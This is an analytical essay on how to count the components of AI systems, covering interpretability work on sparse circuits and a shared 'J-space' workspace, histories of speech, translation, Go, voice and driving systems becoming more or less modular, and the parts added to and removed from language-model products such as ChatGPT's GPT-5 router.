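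The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task uses nine. The share is much smaller for a circuit that decides whether a list of brackets needs one closing bracket or two. The published diagram shows seven nodes and four connections, but the six channels involved have 283 connections. The explanation also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. The researchers had merged some nodes that seemed redundant, which they acknowledge can hide superposition. Depending on what we include, this circuit has between four and 1,500 connections.

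It is still a better explanation than most, because it predicted mistakes nobody had seen. The circuit averages a signal over all the text so far to measure how deeply brackets are nested. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model leave out the second closing bracket. The sparse model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list could also cause the sparse model to make a mistake. Predicting how a part will fail meets the harder half of the legibility test, although each of the three circuits the researchers studied closely took about a day's work.

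Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues improved both ability and readability by making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, but they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Mistral Large 4 uses hundreds or thousands of times as many weights for every token. The researchers think sparse networks are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, but they suggest combining sparse weights with experts, since a model that leaves most experts idle may have less need to pack several computations into the same weights.

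They also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two with "bridges", which translate the activity in each layer of one model into the corresponding activity in the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are promising, but they cover two small decisions in a four-layer model.

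A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models one at a time, which is not true of dense models. It also reports that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Adding up the circuits for 20 tasks would therefore count some parts several times. Pooling the circuits and counting each node once avoids this, but a new task might still add nodes or only reuse old ones.

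### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in an ordinary dense network without retraining it. It writes the network's weights as a sum of simpler pieces, chosen so that each input needs only a few of them. Gao and colleagues cite two versions from 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition.

A table of four weights shows the idea. Suppose a layer turns two inputs into two outputs with the weights

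W = [3 1; 1 3],

where the semicolon separates the rows. We can write this as P + Q, where P = [2 2; 2 2] and Q = [1 −1; −1 1]. If the two inputs are equal, Q gives zero and P does all the work. If they are opposite, such as 1 and −1, P gives zero and Q does all the work. The layer has four nonzero weights and two neurons at each end, but we can describe it as two mechanisms that never operate together on these inputs.

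We could also have split W into its two rows, which would still sum exactly to W. Both pieces would then be active on all of these inputs, so a method that prefers few active pieces chooses P and Q. But if the test data contained only pairs of equal inputs, Q would never matter, and the method could report a single mechanism. The count depends on the data, how strongly the method favours simple pieces, and how many pieces it allows.

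Researchers have not yet agreed on a set of pieces for large dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, from July 2026, still treats finding an interpretable way to divide dense weights as an unsolved problem, and uses sparse models to develop its methods in the meantime. If researchers find such a division, its pieces would be better to count as components than features are, because each piece would be part of the model's machinery and not only a signal passing through it.

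### A workspace that many processes share

Counting experts, circuits or weight components makes it easy to picture a model as a set of separate parts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports a shared workspace that connects such parts in Anthropic's Claude models. The paper draws on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes working in parallel and a small shared store that all of them can read.

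They began with concepts that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the model's activity affects its final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a table, J. They then combined J with the table the model uses to turn activity into words, which gave one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activity in the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at some point. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens and the combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

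These directions also affect reasoning that the model doesn't write out. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 without mentioning a spider, but the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

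Many operations can also use the same representation. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way, the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent changed. Across 16 such operations, on countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. Many processes therefore draw on the J-space, but the lens captures some kinds of content much better than others.

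Much of the model's processing does not use the J-space. When the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions, while the heaviest version of the removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Anthropic's summary for general readers says that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". That claim is rather strong, since the model coped much better with school mathematics when it could write out its working.

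The J-space is small. It typically has about 25 directions active at a time and never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. It operates from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end. Several of the active directions can relate to one idea. After reading only the word "shark", the model also had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" active. When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any moment across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer. The researchers describe their limit on the number of directions as "somewhat arbitrary", and the lens misses concepts that need more than one token.

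Ten processes need 45 links if every pair exchanges information directly, but only ten if each process connects to a common store such as J-space. Each process can then change internally without affecting the others, as long as it keeps to the common format. But the store also gives every process a route to every other, like the shared memory in the earlier example of five programs. These routes seem to be well used, since the model's weights amplify J-space directions about ten times as strongly as random ones, and certain attention heads specialise in passing them from token to token.

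The J-space also passes one kind of test for a module and fails the other. Removing it damages some abilities much more than others, so it has a distinct function. But its connections lead all over the network, while the members of a module should connect mainly to each other. It resembles consumption in Simon's table of industries, which has strong links to most of the economy. A clustering algorithm that looks for groups with weak links between them could miss the J-space, or find no groups because of it.

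The J-space also bears on the dispute between Drexler and Shah over whether the mechanism that joins skills together has to be opaque. Skills seem to meet there in a common format, part of which people can read as words. This supports Drexler's claim that a joining mechanism may be inspectable, but not his picture of separate services. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of self-contained modules. Their results would look the same whether that activity, more than 90% of the total, was neatly divided or thoroughly tangled.

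Most of the evidence comes from one developer's models, which outsiders cannot inspect. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. This shows that the lens works on that model too, but not that the wider claims about a workspace hold for it.

### Which numbers could go into a yearly series

| Number | What has to stay fixed | Suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and active share | Product line; treatment of shared experts and image parts | Easy to compare, but says little about legible parts |
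| Autoencoder features | Dictionary size and penalty | Unsuitable as a total |
| Circuit size | Tasks, accuracy, definition of a node, search method | Best candidate for open models |
| Weight components | Data, penalty and maximum number of pieces | Too early for large models |
| Active J-space directions | Word list, share of layers, comparison with random directions | Possible, but measures capacity and not the number of modules |

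Circuit size is the best candidate because it can be compared between models with different layouts. Gao and colleagues used it to compare sparse and dense models by measuring how small a circuit could do the same task equally well. Repeating this procedure on successive generations of an open model family would show whether a given task was becoming more concentrated or more spread out. Researchers would have to report the circuit's connections to the rest of the network as well as those inside it, because a circuit with many outside connections could otherwise look simpler than it is.

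The search method finds a small circuit but is not guaranteed to find the smallest, and Gao and colleagues often had to remove leftover nodes by hand. Researchers who adopt a better method would have to run it on the older models too, or circuits would seem to shrink even if the models had not changed.

The main obstacle to comparing the J-space across models is vocabulary. The lens has one direction per token, and different models divide text into tokens differently, so a concept can drop out of the measurement because a new model splits its name into two tokens. A comparison should use only words that are single tokens in every model. The published figures compare model sizes more than generations. Swaps like spider-to-ant worked in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

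Expert counts should go in a separate column from all of these and not be added to the number of components in a product. Otherwise, replacing a dense model with a mixture of 128 experts would appear to add 127 parts, even if nobody knew what any of the experts did.

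## Following single tasks from pipelines to end-to-end networks

Engineers have named the parts of speech recognisers and translation programs for decades, so whole systems offer a longer record than the insides of models do. But the choice of systems can reverse the trend. Suppose that over three successive periods, developers build systems for three tasks with these numbers of parts:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
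|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Task B | – | 12 | 4 |
| Task C | – | – | 15 |
| Mean of all tasks | 8 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Newest task | 8 | 12 | 15 |

The count falls for every task with more than one entry, and the mean falls too, but the count for the newest task almost doubles. The fixed-task series would therefore show AI systems getting simpler while the frontier series showed them getting more complex, as Shah predicted.

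The mean is the least useful of these numbers because it depends on how many new tasks arrive. If two new tasks had appeared in period 3, each needing 15 parts, the mean would have risen to 8.75 with no change in tasks A and B.

The next table follows four real tasks over time, keeping each task fixed. A part is anything that someone could replace separately, and trained models have their own column. Dates refer to the paper or launch.

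| Task | Replaceable parts | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 5 (2012), 4 (2014), 3 (2015), 4 (2017), 3 (2019) | 2, 2, 1, 2, 1 |
| Translation | 5 (before 2016), 3 (2016) | 3, 1 |
| Go | 5 (2016), 3 (2017), 2 (2019) | 3, 1, 1 |
| Voice conversation, without safety checks | 3 (2023), 1 (2024) | 3, 1 |

### Speech recognition

A typical speech recogniser of 2012 had five parts. The first turned sound into numbers describing its frequencies. An acoustic model estimated which speech sounds those numbers represented, a pronunciation dictionary listed the sounds in each word, and a language model estimated which sequences of words were likely. A search program then combined all this to find the best sentence.

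The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016) credited Google's deep learning group, Google Brain, with making speech recognition on Android phones almost as good as human transcription. The early gains did not remove any parts, since *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) described replacing the older acoustic model with a neural network and keeping the rest of the pipeline. On Google's voice input, the share of words the system got wrong fell from 16.0% to 12.3%.

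*Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014), from the Chinese company Baidu, removed the pronunciation dictionary by training a network to go directly from sound to letters, but kept a separate language model. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (Chan, Jaitly and colleagues, 2015) showed that a network could also work without the language model, though less accurately. The network got 14.1% of words wrong on its own and 10.3% when a language model re-ranked its guesses, while a conventional system got 8.0% wrong. The system with the fewest parts was not the best, and a strict fixed-task series would leave it out.

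Two years later, *State-of-the-Art Speech Recognition with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Chiu, Sainath and colleagues, 2017) reported that the new design had an error rate of 5.6% on voice searches, against 6.7% for the best conventional system. The researchers had brought back a separate language model to re-rank the network's guesses, because such a model can learn from large amounts of text that has no matching audio. In 2019 Google put a recogniser without a separate language model on its phones. The network took up about 80 megabytes, while the older system's search graph took up nearly two gigabytes.

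The pipeline was easier to correct, an advantage that these error rates do not measure. If it kept getting a surname wrong, an engineer could add the name and its pronunciation to the dictionary. An end-to-end network has no such dictionary, so developers have to retrain it or add a mechanism that steers it towards certain words.

### Machine translation

Before 2016, Google Translate split a sentence into short phrases and looked for likely translations of each. The encyclopedia article *Neural machine translation* lists three separate models in systems of this type, one for translating phrases, one for reordering them and one for judging whether the result was fluent. Adding text preparation and the search for the best combination makes five parts. Schuster (2017), in *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*, described the old system as "Lots of individual pieces" that engineers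 optimised somewhat independently.

The replacement was a single network that reads the whole sentence and writes the translation one piece at a time. Wu, Schuster and colleagues reported in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) that it made about 60% fewer translation errors than the old system on several popular language pairs, as judged by people comparing the two systems' output side by side. Google expected the change to take three years, but according to Schuster it took 13.5 months to launch. By August 2017, the new system covered 97 languages.

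The network still needed two other parts. One split words into smaller units so that the system could handle rare words, and the other was a search program that chose among possible translations. Wu and colleagues found that adjustments to this search, such as a correction for sentence length and a penalty for leaving words untranslated, were essential on real data. Counting the network, the system had three parts, down from five.

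People often quote a much larger number for this change, usually citing Jeff Dean, then the head of Google Brain, for the claim that Translate went from about 500,000 lines of code to 500. The 500 lines rely on TensorFlow, Google's software library for neural networks, which is itself very long, and they leave out most of the work of collecting and cleaning data. The figures also measure lines of code, so they don't show a thousandfold drop in components. The claim does fit Dean's description, in High Scalability's *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google*, of replacing many subsystems, and the complicated code that joins them, with one more general model.

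In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) measured what the older approach still did better. They trained both kinds of system to translate from English to Spanish and scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. With about 400,000 words of training text, the phrase-based system scored 16.4 and the neural one 1.6. The neural system pulled ahead at about 24 million words. This is good evidence for Shah's claim that end-to-end systems win only above a certain amount of data. It also means the part count for translation in 2017 depended on the language.

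It is harder to say whether people lost the ability to understand the system. Pete Warden, then an engineer at Google, argued in *Deep Learning is Eating Software* (2017) that they had not. He wrote that nobody fully understands most large systems anyway, so there is "no real loss in debuggability or control". He was comparing the new network with the whole of the old system, but engineers rarely needed to understand the whole. They could open the table of phrases and see why a particular word had come out wrong.

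### Go

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had five main parts during play. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes them. A policy network suggested promising moves, a value network estimated who was winning, and a much faster, cruder policy played positions out to the end of the game. A tree search used all three, along with a program that encoded the rules of Go, to explore sequences of moves.

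In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reduced the five parts to three. AlphaGo Zero used one network both to suggest moves and to estimate the winner, dropped the fast policy, and kept the search and the rules. It learned only from games against itself and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. Merging the two networks made the program slightly worse at predicting expert moves but much stronger at playing.

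AlphaGo Zero still needed its search. With it, the system reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. The network alone reached 3,055, below the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion in 2015.

MuZero, DeepMind's next system, shows that what we count can determine whether a series rises or falls. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves, so its search did not need the rules of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) divide the learned part into three functions that represent the position, predict how it will change, and evaluate it. Training adjusts all three together, so nobody can replace one without retraining the others. The program therefore has two separately replaceable parts, the learned model and the search. If we count documented functions instead, it has four parts, one more than AlphaGo Zero.

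The trend also depends on the starting date. The strongest Go programs before AlphaGo had a search, fast playouts, learned move preferences and the rules. AlphaGo added a value network, and its successors then removed several parts. Later, the open-source program KataGo brought back some knowledge specific to Go, such as whether stones can escape capture. Its developer, David Wu, reports that this and other improvements together cut the computation needed for training by a factor of about 50.

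### Voice conversation

Until 2024, ChatGPT's voice mode used three models in a chain. The first turned the user's speech into text, the second, a language model, wrote a reply, and the third read the reply aloud. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) reported average delays of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 as the language model and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. Converting speech to text removed tone, background noise and any sign of how many people were speaking, so the language model received none of that information. It also could not produce laughter or singing.

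OpenAI replaced the three older models with GPT-4o, a single network trained on text, images and sound, and the average delay fell to 0.32 seconds. The text passed between the older models had made conversations easy to inspect, so OpenAI had to recreate some of that text and use more models for safety checks. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes transcribing the audio so that an existing text checker could review it, and adding a classifier to stop the model from speaking in an unauthorised voice.

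Chains also remained in use. OpenAI's later guidance on building voice agents offered both designs and recommended the chain to developers who wanted predictable behaviour and a transcript. Both designs hold a conversation, but a call centre that must keep written records has a somewhat different task from a person chatting with a phone.

### Driving

Early self-driving cars used separate programs for perception (finding what is on the road), prediction (estimating where it will go) and planning (choosing a path). In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo describes even finer divisions, with separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. It calls the result "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. Dickmann, an engineer who took part in a well-known automated drive by Mercedes-Benz in 2013,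 adds in *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* (2025) that teams had to repeat part of the engineering and safety work for every new region or type of vehicle. No public source gives a full list of parts for those early cars, so the first entry in this series can only be "many" rather than a number.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) names three parts of the company's current model. A sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and reacts quickly. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. A world decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths for the car. A separate validation layer, the system's fourth part, then checks each path against physical limits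 and traffic laws.

Waymo trains the first three together, so training on errors in the decoder's output also adjusts the other two. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov said in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "end-to-end" describes this kind of training, not a system's layout. Waymo's system is not end-to-end in the narrower sense of one network with no separate stages. Its engineers can still test the encoder by checking whether it has found every object in a scene. But the three parts also exchange learned lists of numbers that no person designed, so replacing one part would probably mean retraining the others.

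The validation layer may be less independent than Waymo says, because the world decoder also produces signals for validating paths. If the encoder misses a pedestrian and the validation layer depends on the encoder's list of objects, both the proposed path and the check will be wrong. Waymo doesn't explain in either of its posts how much the layer relies on its own reading of the sensors.

Tesla went further towards a single network. According to Understanding AI, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the old modular approach had been much easier to debug, but writing human values into code had proved very difficult. One of his examples is a car approaching a small puddle. Whether it should drive through or briefly cross the centre line depends on the puddle's size, the oncoming traffic and the state of the road, and there is no fixed rule for weighing these.

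Sina's *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* (2026), a Chinese account of Elluswamy's talk that June, describes a network that takes in video, navigation, the car's motion and sound, and outputs only two values, steering and acceleration. Elluswamy put the input at about two billion tokens. Video alone would account for about 1.5 billion if each token covers 5 × 5 pixels, given seven cameras, 36 frames a second, five million pixels per frame and 30 seconds of history.

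To answer the complaint that such a network is a black box, Tesla also has it produce outputs that people can read, including the space that objects occupy, traffic signals, lanes, speed limits and a plain-language reason for its decision. Whether any of these outputs counts as a component depends on how the car uses it. In a pipeline, deleting a cyclist from the list of objects changes the planned path because the planner relies only on the list. If the network produces the list alongside its steering, deleting the cyclist may not change the steering. The list would then be useful evidence of what the network had detected, but not a stage in its decision.

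The car also has two computers that run in parallel and check each other, which protects against a hardware fault. But if both run the same network, the second is a copy and doesn't add to the total.

Even Tesla's system was not a single network in late 2026. According to the November release notes for version 15, published in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the car now learns navigation end-to-end for the start and end of a trip, and later releases will extend this to the whole route. The same update replaced the signals behind the driver's display with a model-generated picture. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15’s ‘Reality View’ has one complaint* (2026) reports that the display model has about one billion weights and runs separately from the three-billion-weight driving model, though both use the same vision encoder.

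Wayve, a British company that supplies carmakers, makes the strongest claims for a single network. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the network replaces separate systems for perception, planning, mapping and control. He argues that combining a learned system with a rule-based one often gives "the worst of both worlds". He also says that safety requires special architecture and that more data alone will not remove errors. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram but found no details of what it does.

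These accounts come from companies with commercial interests. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale of operation. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour the company with the longest record. Tesla and Wayve have the opposite incentive, since investors like the idea of one general model. Understanding AI suspects them of playing down their modules. The systems also do different jobs. Waymo's cars have no driver, while the Wayve car that Dickmann rode in needed a person ready to take over.

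The direction is still fairly clear, because all three companies describe moving from many narrow modules to a few large ones. None has publicly shown a complete driving system with only one part, and Anguelov said in 2025 that there was no consensus on whether a driving system should have only one.

### Watson

IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had many more parts than any other system here. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes more than 100 techniques for analysing the question, finding possible answers and weighing the evidence for them. More than 50 components only scored evidence. One might check whether a person proposed as the answer had lived at the right time, another whether the answer was the right type of thing. Another stage learned how much weight to give each score and estimated how likely the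 best answer was to be right, so that Watson could decide whether to buzz.

IBM used the Watson name for many later products, but none was a direct successor that played the same game with fewer parts, so the fixed-task series has only one entry. The closest later comparison comes from language models that were not built for quizzes. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA without looking anything up.

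TriviaQA has no buzzer, opponents or penalty for a wrong answer, so GPT-3 did not have to judge when to stay silent, as Watson did. A careful series would therefore record Watson's count of more than 100 parts and, instead of entering GPT-3 as one part, leave the next entry blank until someone tests a newer system under the same conditions. Leaving Watson out would be worse, since it was one of the most complex AI systems of its time and would raise the frontier series considerably around 2011.

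### Famous cases and pipelines that lasted

All these histories except Watson's are well known because a simpler system replaced a more complicated one. Companies announce such changes and researchers write papers about them, but a team that tries a single network, finds it worse and keeps its pipeline usually publishes nothing. Warden could name only the examples that Google's parent company had made public, though he said it had many more internally. The examples in Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* come from areas where learned systems had already brought improvements.

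Counting only well-known tasks can greatly exaggerate the decline of pipelines. If five out of 20 tasks move to a single network and only those five become famous, someone who studies the famous cases will conclude that every pipeline disappeared, even though 15 survived. The well-known tasks also tend to have plenty of training data. One of Warden's readers pointed out that the reader's own project would start collecting training data only after it went live.

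Pipelines have lasted even in fields where neural networks have been very successful. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, searches databases for related proteins before its network runs, and Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe a final step that tidies up the predicted structure. ESMFold, a later system from Meta, skipped the database search and was much faster, but was less accurate on average. Whether a count of parts includes the search therefore depends on whether it is based on the more accurate system or the faster one.

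Developers can also add separate parts back around a network that had replaced them. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, from 2022, is a single network that turns sound into text. Its timings were unreliable, and on long recordings it could drift or repeat itself. To fix this, *WhisperX* (Bain, Huh and colleagues, 2023) added one model to find where people are speaking and another to work out when each word begins and ends, bringing the total to three.

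Researchers could reduce the bias by listing the tasks before looking at the systems' designs. They might take every task in a set of public competitions from 2010, find the best system for each task every year, and keep the tasks that nobody writes about any more. They should leave an entry blank if no usable description exists, because using the best-known system instead would bring back the same bias.

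## Counting the parts of language-model products since 2023

Products built on language models began with one general model, and developers have been adding parts around it ever since, whereas speech recognisers and translation programs began as pipelines and later lost parts. Chen and colleagues trace the term "compound AI system" to a 2024 post from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, a group at the University of California. The post argued that better results increasingly came from systems with several parts rather than from a language model alone. Developers have also trained models to do the work of some of the added parts, so a product can gain and lose components in the same year.

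One can count all the parts a product contains or only those that a single request uses. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a compound system as a graph. Each node performs an operation, such as running a model or searching a database, and a link between nodes is active only when the request needs it.

Prasad reports that a typical request to an agent at Salesforce triggers two to four model calls. When traffic rose to ten times normal, calls to the model that prepares text for searching also rose tenfold, because every request needs it. Calls to the main language model rose only six- or sevenfold, because the planning step could answer some questions from stored knowledge, and calls to the database tool rose two- or threefold. The number of model calls therefore measures how much the models are used, and a model called four times is still one component.

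### Why developers add parts

Gravara and colleagues sort the common additions into eight patterns, each of which makes up for something a single model does badly. A router estimates how hard a request is and sends it to a cheap or an expensive model. A cascade tries the cheap model first and uses the expensive one only if the first answer scores badly. To improve quality, a sampler collects several answers and picks one, an aggregator combines the output of several models, and a verifier checks an answer and can send it back. A retriever supplies documents because a model's knowledge is limited to what it learned in training, and a tool executor passes exact work such as arithmetic to other software. A guardrail filters requests or answers to enforce rules regardless of what the model does.

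Some of these patterns add more parts than others. A cascade needs at least two models and something to score their answers, while a sampler runs one model repeatedly and needs only a few lines of code to count the votes.

ChatGPT gained many parts between 21 September and 30 October 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for those weeks list new connections to Experian credit reports and to iCloud mail and calendars. Users could now call plugins, which link ChatGPT to other software, during voice conversations. They could also set a task to start automatically when something changed in a connected app. OpenAI also introduced dots, which are agents that keep working between conversations, and let GPT-6 Pro run several agents in parallel.

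Few of these entries can be counted directly. A dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, a model that ChatGPT already used, so it adds no trained model. But it has its own cloud computer and can send text messages through an outside company, Linq. The parallel agents in GPT-6 Pro may all be copies of one program. The same notes list a payment method for Vietnam and a way to hide chats behind a PIN, neither of which is part of the AI system.

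The number of models behind ChatGPT's voice conversation has risen again since GPT-4o replaced a chain of three. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Voice, which by then ran on GPT-Live-1, could use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra to search or reason through a harder question. Voice conversation therefore now uses at least two trained models, although the second is used only for some answers.

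### The GPT-5 router

The router in ChatGPT is the best-documented case of a part that was added and then mostly removed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the document on safety and behaviour released with the model on 7 August 2025, describes five trained parts: a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, a smaller version of each for users who had reached their usage limits, and the router. The router chose a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and wording such as "think hard about this".

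OpenAI kept training the router on signals from use, including when people switched models by hand, which answers they preferred, and whether answers were correct. A router trained this way depends on both models. If OpenAI improved the fast model enough to handle some questions that had needed the reasoning model, the router would have to learn to send those questions to the fast model.

Users complained loudly at the launch. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI soon brought back the older GPT-4o and said it had fixed faults in the routing. Anand Chowdhary, co-founder of an AI sales company, told the magazine: "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose laboratory studies routing, believed that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, but he could not confirm it. If a specialist could not establish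 this from outside, no one without OpenAI's access could see clearly how this component worked.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching between models for users of the free and cheap Go plans, who then got GPT-5.2 Instant by default. According to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025), OpenAI said it wanted to give users more control over which model they used. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* put more weight on people's preference for quick answers, and noted that the new default was also the cheapest model in its series.

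Paying users kept the router for longer. In March 2026 OpenAI moved it into a settings menu and named it "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). When GPT-5.5 was current, the Instant model could still pass requests to the Thinking model, and OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might show no sign of the reasoning if it was brief.

By late October 2026, users mostly made the choice themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider for the amount of thinking. GPT-6 Sol serves the four settings from Instant to Extra High, and GPT-6 Astra serves the Pro setting. Automatic extra thinking remains an option for Business customers. Free and Go users have a single model, Luna, for everyday and harder answers, although OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about whether it is the GPT-5.6 or the GPT-6 version.

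OpenAI had written in the system card that it planned to combine the fast and the reasoning model "in the near future", and the arrangement of October 2026 fits that plan. This doesn't prove that the two were combined, because one product name can cover more than one set of weights. The model also did not take over all of the router's work, since the user now decides, with a slider, how much thinking a question gets. A component count can therefore fall because the developer has handed a job to users.

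Simpler switching rules remain. Subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro move automatically to GPT-5.6 with a medium amount of thinking. This fallback does part of what the original system did, but anyone who knows the rule can predict the switch.

### Parts that developers trained into the model

In *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Schiestle and Imbrie (2025) describe how developers first make something work using separate parts, then train a model to do it without them. They count parts as one model if a single training process sets their weights together. Anything outside that process that changes the data, such as a retriever or a template that rewords questions, is a separate component.

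Step-by-step reasoning is the best-known case. Language models solved more problems when the prompt told them to work through the steps before answering. A developer could put this instruction in a template, which gave the system two parts, the template and the model. OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason in steps without being told, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, so the template was no longer necessary.

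The template was a tiny component, and it was never part of the system if users typed the instruction themselves. But absorbing it into the model made the system harder to inspect, because anyone with the template could read its instruction, while OpenAI kept o1's chain of reasoning hidden.

OneGen, from researchers with the Chinese company Ant Group, removed a larger part, the separate model that finds documents. Systems that look up documents before answering normally represent each question twice, once in that model and once in the language model that writes the answer. OneGen uses the language model's internal representation for both tasks, so it needs one trained model instead of two, although the store of documents remains. Schiestle and Imbrie found no evidence of wide adoption when they wrote in July 2025.

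The Canadian company Cohere trained its Command R models specifically to work with retrieved documents, but kept separate models, called Embed and Rerank, to find and sort them. The number of parts stays the same, but coupling may increase because the language model is now trained for a particular kind of input.

Safety researchers have also moved separate parts into the model. A control vector is a direction inside a network, such as one associated with honesty, that separate software adds or subtracts while the model runs. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety first built systems with control vectors, then used what they learned to develop circuit breakers, a form of further training that interrupts the internal patterns behind harmful answers. According to Schiestle and Imbrie, circuit breakers worked better against attacks than training the model to refuse, with a relatively small loss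 of helpfulness.

Training a function into the model does not always remove the part outside the model that does the same job. OpenAI describes protections trained into GPT-5.6 alongside real-time checks and monitoring. The function then exists in both places, so the component count doesn't fall.

All these cases come from a report about absorption, so they cannot show how often parts are absorbed rather than kept separate. Schiestle and Imbrie also describe the opposite movement, in which developers built retrieval systems around language models after finding that the models could use facts placed in their prompts. This cycle of absorbing parts and adding new ones is close to what Shah predicted.

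Some parts have been removed without being absorbed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 28 May 2026 the company dropped canvas, a separate workspace for writing and code, from its GPT-5.5 models in ChatGPT and moved its functions into blocks inside ordinary replies. On 26 October it stopped affected Enterprise customers from creating new custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular job) and directed them to plugins instead, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. In both cases the function moved, so anyone who recorded only the removals would wrongly conclude that the product had shrunk.

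### One model in two harnesses

The same trained model can get very different results depending on the software around it. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number that people needed.

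OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of only 7.8% to the test's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of that record when it exceeded 175,000 characters.

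OpenAI changed both settings. Its own harness kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company ends by recommending its own programming interface to developers, so it had a reason to publicise the result.

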